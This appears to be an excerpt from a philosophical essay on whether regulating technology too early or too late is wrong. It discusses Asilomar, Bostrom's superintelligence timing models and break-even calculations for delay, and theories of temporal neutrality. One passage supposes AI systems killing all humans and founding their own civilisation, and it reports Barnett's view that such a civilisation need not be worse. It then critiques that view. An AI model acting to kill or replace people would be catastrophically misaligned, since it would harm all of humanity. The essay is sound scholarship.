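A regulator can approve a drug too soon, and scientists and governments can also restrict something too soon. The standard example of a restriction that came too soon involves recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments. They feared that someone might turn a harmless microbe into one that resisted antibiotics, made toxins or caused cancer. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

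The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in 1976, began revising them as experiments produced data, and had relaxed most of them by the early 1980s. Some of the safety protocols remain in force in the United States, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*.

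The danger now appears to have been imaginary, but that doesn't show that the pause came too early. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. Yet a driver who stops at a level crossing has not stopped too soon just because no train comes. Berg and his colleagues were not at fault, because they stopped briefly, while they knew little, to find out more. The harmlessness of the microbes doesn't change that, just as Sudland's officials were at fault even though the buyers stayed well.

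The conference is easier to criticise for reaching a conclusion too soon. Public interest groups did not take part, as InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes, and many people complained that scientists were making policy on a matter that concerned everyone. Berg says the conference succeeded partly because the scientists settled the issue before an "entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition" could form, which seems like an admission of fault to anyone who thinks the public has a claim to deliberate.

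In 1971, after hearing about an experiment Berg was planning, the microbiologist Robert Pollack warned against letting researchers do the first, messiest work in secret and then present everyone else with a fait accompli. Rulemakers can likewise present everyone else with rules that are already settled.

But Fredrickson (1991), who directed the NIH for most of this period, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that half a decade of hearings, town meetings, draft laws and lawsuits followed. The NIH also held a public review of its draft rules and later brought a wider range of people onto the committee that oversaw them. The public therefore had a chance to object before the technology was entrenched, although the scientists had chosen the starting point.

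Critics also blamed the conference for leaving out biological weapons, gene therapy and genetically modified food. Berg answers that these lay far in the future, and that the participants expected others to deal with them as they became "imminent and estimable". But people may be able to estimate a problem years before it is imminent, and if they wait until it is imminent, they may have too little time to prevent it.

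### Ethics before the technology exists

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking for a technology's moral problems while people can still change its design. This would ease the Collingridge dilemma, but only if early judgements about the technology are worth having.

Critics object on moral grounds that asking what very powerful AI would do to society supports companies that want the public to believe such AI is coming. They also argue that attention to imagined harms may distract from present ones, and that scholars who dwell on catastrophe offer no guidance for the more likely futures in which society changes greatly but survives.

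Other objections rest on how badly people predict social change. People often reason as if a technology's effects followed from its design alone. Lazar gives the example of early warnings that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers, when the outcome was much more complicated.

Lazar replies that ethicists should make smaller claims. They should ask which dangers and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems appeared in today's institutions, rather than predict how the world will go. Such conditional claims don't serve as advertising for anyone's product, and they leave room for people to change the result. He also doubts that concern for future harms must reduce concern for present ones, and regards this as an empirical question.

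He argues that discrimination by machine-learning systems has harmed minorities less than many feared because researchers exposed the problem early and proposed remedies. He may be right, but he doesn't estimate how much harm there would have been otherwise. Polanyi's claim that the Crown slowed enclosure has the same weakness.

Lazar thinks early work is most useful when progress is rapid, wide use may soon follow discovery, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some means of influencing them. He also sets a limit, which he calls the technological horizon. It encloses the futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and institutions. Speculation about what lies beyond it seldom gives people reason to take any particular action, and they usually do better to wait for evidence. Like Berg, he requires that a problem be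 estimable, but he would not wait for it to become imminent.

People can disagree about where the horizon lies. Lazar suspects that even AI capable of rapidly changing every part of society falls within it, because he sees a real chance of such AI within a decade and expects today's leading companies to build it along broadly familiar lines. Someone who expects a different kind of machine, or a very different world by then, should think the work is premature.

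His essay is about thinking early, which takes few resources and which people can abandon. Applying its argument to legislation needs further justification, because a premature law binds people and may outlast the beliefs behind it, as the American ban on carcinogenic food additives did. An institution may therefore be right to commission research now, impose a short pause next year and wait five years before passing a permanent statute.

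### Timeliness instead of speed

Anyone who thinks both that governments banned asbestos too late and that the FDA approved ddC too soon values timeliness, or acting at the right moment. She cannot value speed in itself without counting the haste over ddC as a point in its favour, or slowness in itself without praising the delay over asbestos. This rules out the claim that earliness or slowness is good in itself, but not the claims that bad timing can wrong someone or spoil a fair procedure.

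Timeliness means little until we specify what makes a moment the right one. If the right moment is the one that produces the best results, then calling a response timely only means that its timing produces the best results.

Sometimes a promise or a rule sets when a response is due. At the time of the AIDS protests, the FDA had 180 days to decide on a company's application, so a decision that took 300 was late, whatever happened to the patients. But outcomes may still be the reason for the rule even though it doesn't mention them, since whoever chose 180 days rather than 360 presumably weighed patients' need for drugs against reviewers' need for time.

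The claim to deliberate limits when a final decision can be made, whether or not the result is good. The decision must come late enough for people to take part, but before entrenchment. These limits may be ten years apart, and the claim doesn't favour any date between them, so it may give no reason to decide in time to help a patient with a year to live.

The most natural rule for a regulator is to act once it has enough evidence, but how much is enough depends on what could go wrong. The FDA accepted less complete data for drugs against fatal diseases than it would have for a headache pill, and rightly, because a dying patient loses more by waiting. Any plausible standard of evidence has to reflect such stakes, so the right time for most decisions about technology depends at least partly on the possible outcomes.

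Even if outcomes determine the right moment to act, missing it may be wrong for other reasons too. A lender may set a date because her rent is due that week, but a borrower who misses it breaks his word even if she turns out not to need the money. Similarly, officials should open a drug's file promptly out of concern for patients' lives, but patients can resent its being left unopened even if the drug was useless. An outcome theorist will answer that the reasons promptness is a good policy fully explain the patients' resentment.

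## How much of the importance of timing can outcomes explain?

Someone who cares only about outcomes can still think acting at the wrong moment is a very serious mistake. Economists and philosophers have built models that weigh the harms and benefits of acting sooner or later, without assuming that timing matters in itself. In some of these models the best choice is to wait for decades, and in others it is to go ahead at once despite a large risk of disaster.

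### Option value

A common rule is to take a step if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this rule can fail when the step is irreversible and better information will come later. They were writing about whether to develop wild land, but the same reasoning applies to a technology that may become entrenched.

Suppose a country can adopt a technology this year or next year, but can never withdraw it. Adopting it this year brings an immediate benefit worth 10. The technology has a three in four chance of being harmless. From next year on, it is worth 100 if it is harmless and −200 if it is harmful. Scientists will know by next year whether it is harmful.

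- Adopt now: 10 + (¾ × 100) − (¼ × 200) = 35
- Wait, then adopt only if it is harmless: ¾ × 100 = 75

Waiting is worth 40 more than adopting now, because the country gives up 10 and avoids a one-in-four chance of losing 200. Adopting now still has a positive expected value, so a country following the common rule would go ahead instead of waiting.

If the scientists learned nothing in the meantime, the country would face the same gamble next year, and waiting would be worth only 25. The information therefore adds 50. This is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It disappears if the country can withdraw the technology, because the country should then adopt now, collect the 10, and drop the technology if it proves harmful, for a total of 85. If this year's benefit were 60 instead of 10, the country should adopt now even if it could never withdraw the technology.

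Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* uses this reasoning to support keeping as many options open as possible in governing AI. But waiting can close options too, as when a patient dies before regulators approve a drug. A decision-maker therefore has to ask which possible mistakes people could still correct.

### Adopting a risky technology gradually

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some sectors using it would then be unable to switch back, just as schools might not be able to get rid of chatbots after learning that they harm pupils. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that a more capable technology does more damage, since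 a system that writes better can also produce better disinformation.

Society learns by watching. In the paper's example, there is at first a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead, and if one does, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Every quiet year is a little evidence that none is coming. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. A planner who wants the most output, net of damage, should adopt the technology in a sector once

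this year's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × the loss if the sector is stuck

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, *λ* is the yearly chance that it arrives if so (5% in the example), and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back (one half). The left side grows as the new technology pulls ahead, and *μ* shrinks, so every sector eventually adopts the technology, starting with the safest. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure there will be no disaster.

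The example assumes that the old technology grows by 2% a year and that a disaster would cost a sector between one and five times its output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

A better technology should sometimes spread more slowly, because its capacity for damage also grows faster and because more of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay at the start forfeits only a small part of the total. Under the paper's formula and numbers, a sector that stands to lose three times its output should wait about 35 years in the slower case and about 48 in the faster one. But a sector that stands to lose only as much as it produces should wait about 18 years in the slower case and about 9 in the faster one, because the gains from switching arrive sooner.

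Faster progress justifies slower adoption only where the possible damage is large. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, adoption should still be gradual, but faster growth should speed it up. They add that faster adoption may also be right if regulation can prevent misuse. But even a small chance of very large damage justifies a longer wait.

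The result also depends on the model's assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. This assumption fits misuses that experts can spot early, but not harms that appear only when the technology is widely used. The paper acknowledges that people might learn more by trying the technology in a few sectors first, and leaves this for future work.

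In this model, private firms adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that ruins a democracy. The paper's remedies are taxes on the technology's use and a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors. Using a different model, the economist Joshua Gans finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That could work if courts still function after the disaster and companies are able to pay.

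Acemoglu and Lensman take their estimates of growth and risk from forecasts and a survey of AI experts, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrative. They count the output lost by waiting, but not any deaths that result when a useful technology comes late. Including such deaths would weaken the case for waiting.

### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

Nick Bostrom has analysed delay both for all possible future people and for those alive now. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers everyone who might live if humanity spreads through space. It concludes that reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, matters far more than reaching that future quickly. Suppose a successful civilisation would last a billion equally good years. Raising the probability of achieving it by one percentage point would then be worth ten million of those years, while a century's delay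 would lose only a hundred.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day without it.

The simplest version of his model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone's risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success gave people only 60 more years, the limit would be 33%.

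Few people would bet their lives on such odds, partly because most of us value the next ten years more than ten years in the distant future. Bostrom accounts for this preference with a standard formula from health economics, but in the simple model it lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%, because the potential gain of 1,400 years is so large.

Launching later may be better than either launching now or never. In the timing model, people die at a constant yearly rate *m*₀ (1/40) before the launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

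*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. The table gives the results for several cases. Each yearly fall is a percentage of the current risk, so a 10% fall reduces a 20% risk to 18%.

| Risk of catastrophe now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | wait 7 months |
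| 20% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | wait 9.4 years | wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | wait 14 years | wait 14 years | wait 4.6 years |

An early launch is often best when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because most of the work is soon done. The longest waits are justified when research moves at a moderate pace or the initial risk is very high.

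These dates also depend on other assumptions. If people care 3% less about each successive year, which temporal neutrality forbids, the eight-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years because distant centuries count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice in that case is again to launch at once.

Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then test the system itself. In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, the best launch date depends on the results, with developers launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. He says that the analysis does not by itself support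 any particular policy, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing the work into secret or military programmes.

### The break-even for a year's delay

A simpler calculation shows what a single year of delay has to achieve. Let *p* be the chance that launching now ends in a catastrophe that kills everyone, and *d* the share of people who die during a year's delay. Assume that only people who live to see a successful launch benefit from it. If developers launch now, each person has a 1 − *p* chance of benefiting. If they wait a year and this cuts the risk by *x*, a person must first survive the year and then the launch must succeed, so the chance is (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *x*). Delay pays if the second number is larger, which means that

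*x* > (1 − *p*)*d* / (1 − *d*)

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. In Bostrom's timing model, the threshold is about 2.2 points, because the model assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, more than three times the actual rate. That assumption gives a sensible average lifespan, but it overestimates deaths in the first few years and so overstates the harm of a short delay.

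On these numbers, a duty of good timing can be strong even when only outcomes count. If a year's delay would cut the risk by three points, skipping it would lead to about 250 million deaths in expectation, while waiting would lead to about 56 million. If the delay would not reduce the risk, those 56 million deaths would bring no benefit. By comparison, repaying a debt late is a tiny wrong when the lateness harms no one.

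The threshold is lower if success brings a smaller benefit. If it adds only 20 years to each life, someone who dies during the delay misses 20 years instead of nearly 1,400, while a catastrophe would still take all the years everyone had left. The threshold then falls to about 0.2 points. It falls below 0.1 if we also count the extra year that delay gives people who would have died in a catastrophe anyway.

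Medical progress without superintelligence would also make waiting less harmful. Commenters on the web forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is. He does model a sharp fall in death rates as a variation on his main case, but doesn't assign it a probability. He agrees that it would justify longer waits, especially for people who do not discount the future much.

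Counting future generations changes the answer most. Deaths from old age during the delay barely affect whether humanity has a long future, so *d* becomes the chance that something else, such as a war, ends civilisation in that year. If this chance is one in a thousand, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by about 0.09 percentage points. Binder (2021) weighs the two dangers this way in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and he notes that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk.

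Even a modest concern for later generations greatly extends the wait in Bostrom's formula. One LessWrong commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. In the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, this assumption extends the wait from eight months to almost eleven years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

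The researcher Jan Kulveit and others in the LessWrong discussion object that people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end, so an analysis that counts only their own years of life misdescribes what they want. Bostrom replies that people's concern for their children is partly offset by their wish for their parents to live. He does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thinks its implications are worth working out. He adds that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people in the distant future. That seems true, but a government can put current citizens first and still care whether anyone comes after them.

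### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, accepts that delay is sometimes justified. He would accept a one-year delay for a ten-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction, but not a ten-year delay for a one-point cut. Both judgements are consistent with the break-even formula, by which a ten-year delay would have to cut a 10% risk by about seven points. He thinks the actual risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

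Barnett's main objection is to the use of *Astronomical Waste* in arguments about AI. An asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave a universe without intelligent life, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps settle other planets. He concludes that eight billion lives are at stake rather than the whole future, and that people who say otherwise are favouring their own species. If he is right, the calculation for existing people is the one that matters.

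One reply is that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case their civilisation could be worth nothing. Barnett answers that a mind does not seem to need a biological brain to matter morally. Others reply that AI systems would probably not care about what people care about, such as friendship or art. Barnett asks whose values they mean, since people disagree among themselves, and says we should not assume without evidence that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one.

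The AI civilisation might be better than the human one, but his conclusion requires the two to be about equally valuable in expectation. If the AI civilisation were worth only 90% as much, losing a tenth of the value of a billion-year future would still outweigh the loss from a few years' delay. The fact that its founders killed eight billion people would also be some evidence that its values were bad. Someone could also simply prefer a human future, though that preference relies on more than impartial concern for wellbeing.

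Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict effects so far ahead. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and nobody would start a war for its supposed benefits in a billion years. He thinks advocates of delay need to show that it would permanently improve the future, not just postpone a time when AI systems run the world. This uncertainty is a serious problem for claims about which laws or values will last, but extinction is an exception because its main long-term effect on humanity is easy to predict. If delay prevents extinction, at least some of the benefit is permanent, though another disaster could still follow.

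His third objection is that people make technologies safer by using them. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia improved because engineers and doctors saw what went wrong and fixed it, so a halt would stop the learning. This challenges Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn equally fast however little they use a technology. The objection is persuasive for faults that kill a few people at a time, but nobody can revise a design after an accident that ends humanity. People could also go on learning from today's AI systems while developers waited to build stronger ones. If adapting to a technology takes experience, that is a reason to introduce it step by step, and therefore more slowly.

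### Who decides, and who is owed an answer

The break-even of 0.7 points is an average, and few people's own break-even is close to it. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, so a year's delay is worthwhile for her if it cuts a 10% risk by as little as 0.06 points. A very old man with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year would gain nothing from the delay even if it removed the risk entirely. Bostrom recognises this conflict and says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would bring the date forward. Whether the 20-year-old and the old man should have any say in the date is a further question.

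The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for writing nothing about consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people. A company that launched without asking anyone could expose people to the same risk as one that launched on the same day after a worldwide vote. The two launches would score equally in the models, but Häggström would object to the first even if its date was the best.

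An average also doesn't show how a decision treats each person. A LessWrong commenter imagines a technology that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the simple model favours using it. Bostrom replies that the model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that it ignores how the years are distributed. A two-year rise in the average does not justify the decision to the people it would kill.

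Barnett does more than add up lives when he compares a government that blocks AI research to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. His comparison uses the Abigail Alliance's distinction between stopping a rescue and failing to attempt one, and it implies that governments owe a justification to the people they keep waiting. But developers who launch a system that may kill everyone also impose a risk on people by force, and they would owe a justification to everyone they endanger.

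## Is timing only instrumentally important?

Economic models can make good timing matter a great deal without treating it as important in itself. But people who think timing matters only through outcomes still have to explain why the debt repaid a year late and Sudland's ten years of inaction seem wrong, even though neither delay harmed anybody. They can argue that dates never matter in themselves, that we have already counted the lateness as something else, that our reaction is a useful habit applied where it doesn't fit, or that we are condemning the officials and not the delay.

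### Neutrality between dates

The English utilitarian Sidgwick (1907) wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He thought that the date alone gives no reason to prefer one time to another, though people could reasonably prefer a pleasure today because it is more certain than one next year, or value a week ten years from now more highly because they will be better able to enjoy it. John Rawls, who rejected utilitarianism, agreed. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* describes this as a rare point of agreement between leading Kantians and utilitarians.

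This seems to be a problem for anyone who thinks lateness can be wrong in itself. If it doesn't matter in itself whether a man falls ill in May or June, why should it matter whether a parliament acts in May or June, when the date of the law affects nobody's health?

The principle is open to doubt. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man called Proximus, who cares more about the near future and would rather have intense pain later than mild pain now. Proximus seems irrational, and the blog post *Temporal Neutrality* (2007) agrees that mere differences in timing cannot have rational significance. But it also discusses Parfit's objections to this view. For example, people are relieved when a pain is over, and their relief seems sensible even though it gives weight to whether the pain is past or future.

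Someone who thinks lateness can be wrong doesn't need these objections, because she can fully accept neutrality. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, defines it as attaching no significance in itself to when benefits and harms occur within a person's life. This definition concerns how much benefits and harms are worth, not what people owe each other. A mended pipe is worth no more in Leeds than in York, but a plumber who promised to come to a house in Leeds breaks his word if he goes to York instead. A promise can specify a date in the same way. If the borrower had promised to repay his neighbour in September, letting 1 March pass would not have been wrong, so he didn't need to think 1 March was better than any other day.

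Temkin argues in *Neutrality and the Relations between Different Possible Locations of the Good* that we should treat time differently from space when we assess outcomes. He may be right, but the comparison with the plumber depends only on the fact that a duty can specify a time or a place, not on treating the two alike.

Neutrality rules out the idea that early dates are better in themselves, but it allows timing to matter as part of something valuable, such as a good life. Brink considers the view that a life is better when misfortune comes before success than when the same amounts of each come in the opposite order. He doesn't defend this view, but he thinks it is coherent and compatible with neutrality, because on this view the order matters only as part of what makes the whole life good.

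Sidgwick would not have been satisfied with the reply about promises, because he did not find it self-evident that people ought to keep their promises and thought the rule needed further justification. But it is his utilitarianism that rules out deadlines that bind regardless of results, not his neutrality about time, which Rawls accepted without accepting utilitarianism.

Neutrality about timing within a single life also doesn't automatically extend to whole societies. Brink explains that the traditional reason for sacrificing now for a later benefit is that the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit. A woman who puts up with the dentist's drill today avoids toothache next year. When a government makes people wait, somebody else often benefits. A weaver who went hungry in 1810 got nothing back when his grandchildren's wages rose. Even someone who accepts neutrality within a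 life may therefore care which generation gets the benefit.

### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose a woman complains to a hospital that she waited nine hours in pain, that people who arrived after her saw a doctor first, and that nobody told her why. If she adds that the hospital was slow, the manager can fairly reply that this is not a further complaint. A critic can give the same reply to someone who complains about a slow government. Once we have counted the suffering, risk, unfairness and disrespect involved in a delay, the delay itself seems to make no further moral difference.

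Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows exactly what goes wrong when we add up things that overlap. Let *v* stand for the value of a fact. The obvious rule is that two facts together are worth the sum of what each is worth:

*v*(X and Y) = *v*(X) + *v*(Y)

But if Y is the same fact as X, then "X and X" is just X, so *v*(X) = 2*v*(X), which is possible only if *v*(X) is zero. Since X could be any fact, the rule implies that nothing has any value. Brown's corrected rule adds only the part of the second fact that does not overlap with the first:

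*v*(X and Y) = *v*(X) + *v*(if X, then Y)

Brown does not discuss delay, but his rule fits the objection well. Let X be the fact that officials unfairly kept a family waiting, and Y the fact that the family waited. Nobody can be kept waiting unfairly without waiting, so "if X, then Y" is true in every possible case. Brown's system gives a value of zero to any statement that is true in every possible case, so counting the wait as well as the unfairness leaves the overall value unchanged.

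The objection is right that lateness is not an extra item on the list, but it doesn't follow that lateness matters only as a means to something else. The officials treated the family unfairly by making them wait, and without the wait there would have been no unfair treatment. The wait was part of that treatment and did not cause the unfairness in the way that asbestos dust causes disease. This is the constitutive view, on which timing matters as part of how people are treated.

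Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, helps explain why people overlook this possibility. She argues that philosophers often mix up two questions when they contrast what is good in itself with what is good as a means. One is whether we value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The other is whether it has its value in itself or gets it from another source. If we confuse these questions, we may treat anything whose value depends on something else as a mere means.

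Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts most of this but adds a case that Korsgaard's categories leave out. Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He values it neither for its own sake, since a similar ring from a shop would mean nothing to him, nor for its effects. A blog post, *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), similarly separates whether we value a thing as a means from whether it contributes value to something larger.

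Lateness could be bad in a similar way. Repaying a neighbour late is bad because she had a claim to the money by a certain date. If she had no such claim, paying in April rather than March would not be a fault. The badness of the lateness therefore depends on her claim rather than on the effects of paying late.

This reply fits the case of a defendant who gets an hour to prepare better than that of someone whom an official ignores for a year out of contempt. The official could have shown the same contempt with an immediate insult, so the delay is not necessary to the wrong.

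The objection assumes that we have already counted unfairness and disrespect, but someone who thinks only outcomes matter can count them only if they are outcomes. If she uses the ordinary idea of an outcome, she can count only the suffering and perhaps the risk. She could widen the idea to include how people are treated, but then most people who think timing matters in itself could agree with her, leaving little to dispute.

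### A useful habit misfiring

Most delays in dealing with danger do harm, so people have good reason to learn to condemn delay without calculating its effects each time. They may then go on condemning it in an imaginary case where they are told it did no harm. A person on a glass floor above a canyon may feel frightened for a similar reason, even when she knows the glass will hold. Such an argument is usually called a debunking argument, because it explains why people hold a belief without assuming that the belief is true.

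In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Shelly Kagan (1992) asks whether the distribution of wellbeing matters in itself, or only seems to because it usually affects how much wellbeing there is. Sudland invites a similar doubt about timing. Readers are told that all the later buyers stayed well by luck, but they also know that selling a deadly material for ten years would almost always make somebody ill, and that knowledge is hard to set aside.

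But the same argument applies to much else. Breaking promises usually does harm too, and so does convicting people without letting them prepare a defence. If the harm that delay usually does explains away the feeling that Sudland's delay was wrong, then the harm these acts usually do also explains away the feeling that it is wrong to break a promise to a dying man when nobody will ever know, or to give a guilty defendant a sham trial.

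Sidgwick largely accepted this kind of argument. He thought that if moral rules are broadly means to wellbeing, this supports subordinating them to principles about wellbeing. He reasoned the same way about freedom, and thought it paradoxical that people would still commonly value it if they were certain it did nothing for general happiness. His position is consistent, but a reader who thinks that a sham trial wrongs a guilty man cannot use the same argument to deny that lateness matters in itself without explaining why it doesn't apply to the trial.

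Habit may explain some of the strength of our reaction to lateness, even if it does not explain all of it. Many people who think carefully about the sham trial remain as sure as ever that it is wrong, but their objection to a harmless delay often weakens as the example more clearly rules out any harm. The neighbour who had forgotten about her £500 would be content with an apology.

Sidgwick also suggests that a debunking argument must show that a belief's causes tend to make it false. He says that nobody had shown this about the principles he regarded as self-evident. Showing that a habit is useful isn't enough, because a useful habit can still lead people to true beliefs. The feeling about delay is also quite selective, since few people mind a harmless delay that had a good reason. If the feeling were only a crude alarm, it would presumably go off in those cases too. A debunker can answer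 that unjustified delays do more harm on average than justified ones, so a more selective alarm would also be more useful. This reply is plausible, and it leaves the argument undecided.

Even if usefulness fully explains why timing matters, acting late might still be wrong when it does no harm. Kagan distinguishes listing the factors that make acts right or wrong, such as breaking promises or causing harm, from explaining why those factors are on the list. Rule consequentialists, for example, explain the list by holding that the correct moral rules are the ones that would have the best results overall. Suppose the best rules include one requiring officials to act on safety warnings within thirty days unless they have a good reason to wait. An official who breaks this rule acts wrongly even if, by luck, the delay does no harm, because the rule has no exception for such cases.

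Under rule consequentialism, timing matters apart from the results of the particular act, but only because of the results of having a rule about timing. Whether timing is only instrumentally important therefore depends on whether the question is about what makes an act wrong or what justifies the rule. Critics have long thought that rule consequentialists cannot explain why anyone should follow a rule when breaking it does no harm. But officials seldom know in advance when breaking a rule will be harmless.

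### Blame without a further wrong

A slow institution may deserve blame even if its delay wronged no one. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) separates whether an action is permissible from what it means. Allan Gibbard's review of the book, *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the difference with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture, but only for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but for reasons that have nothing to do with the man.

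Scanlon uses the distinction to explain why terrorism seems worse than bombing a military target, even when both kill the same number of civilians. He thinks we confuse whether an attack is permissible with how the attackers reasoned if we conclude from this difference that their aims decide what they are permitted to do. On his account, blame is a response to an action's meaning, not its permissibility.

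Someone could make the same point about Sudland, though Scanlon is not writing about slow governments. An earlier ban would have helped nobody, so the facts gave the officials no reason to hurry. But they didn't know this, and what they did know gave them a very strong reason. Brink notes that philosophers who distinguish these two kinds of reason commonly tie praise and blame to the second kind, because people can act only on what they are in a position to know. The officials therefore deserve blame for ignoring a reason they had, and we can explain our reaction without supposing that the delay was wrong in itself.

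This seems right if a parliament takes nine years to consider a harmless technology because its members find the subject dull, as long as nobody was entitled to an answer by a particular date.

The explanation fits less well when somebody did have such a claim. Suppose two borrowers each miss the date for repaying a neighbour, one out of spite and the other because of a bank error he could not have foreseen. Only the first deserves blame, but neither neighbour has her money on the day she was entitled to it, and the second borrower would still apologise. A third borrower pays on the day, but only to win his neighbour's trust so that he can swindle her later. He deserves blame although he is not late. If lateness were only a sign of bad character, it would not be so easy to find cases where one occurs without the other.

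Institutions can also be late without anyone in them being careless. A health ministry might send the housing ministry a report about a dangerous material, and each might reasonably believe that the other was dealing with it. Ten years could then pass without a public warning, though no official had shown contempt for the public or ignored a report he thought was his to act on. The people living with the material might still say that their government owed them a warning. Their complaint is weaker than one against officials who read the report and did not care, so the officials' attitudes explain part of our reaction to Sudland. But if these residents have any complaint at all, attitudes do not explain all of it.

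An act can be wrong even if things would have gone the same way without it, though some people deny this and so resist the conclusion above. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time, but this does not make Franz's act any less wrong. We therefore cannot settle whether an act is wrong just by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The case doesn't prove that harmless delay is wrong, because Franz tortured someone, whereas Sudland's delay left nobody ill.

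### What a pair of cases can show

All these arguments rely on imagined cases, and Kagan doubts that such cases show as much as philosophers often think. He mainly criticizes a well-known pair of cases by James Rachels. In the first, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the second, Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought that Jones was just as bad as Smith, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die.

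In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected to the inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that Rachels assumes a factor that matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases where it alone varies. This in turn assumes that each factor adds or subtracts a separate amount, and that the sum is the act's moral status. But someone could describe a different pair in which killing seems much worse than letting die. If each pair settled the question in general, killing would be both worse and not worse. Kagan also asks why the factors should combine by addition rather than multiplication or in some other way.

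Suppose, for illustration, that the wrongness of a harmless delay equals its length in years multiplied by the strength of somebody's claim to prompt action, from 0 to 5. If nobody has a claim, a one-year delay and a ten-year delay both score 0. If somebody has a claim of strength 5, the delays score 5 and 50. On this scale, the length of a delay matters in itself only when somebody has a claim. A philosopher who looked at only one of these cases would wrongly conclude that it never matters in itself or that it always does.

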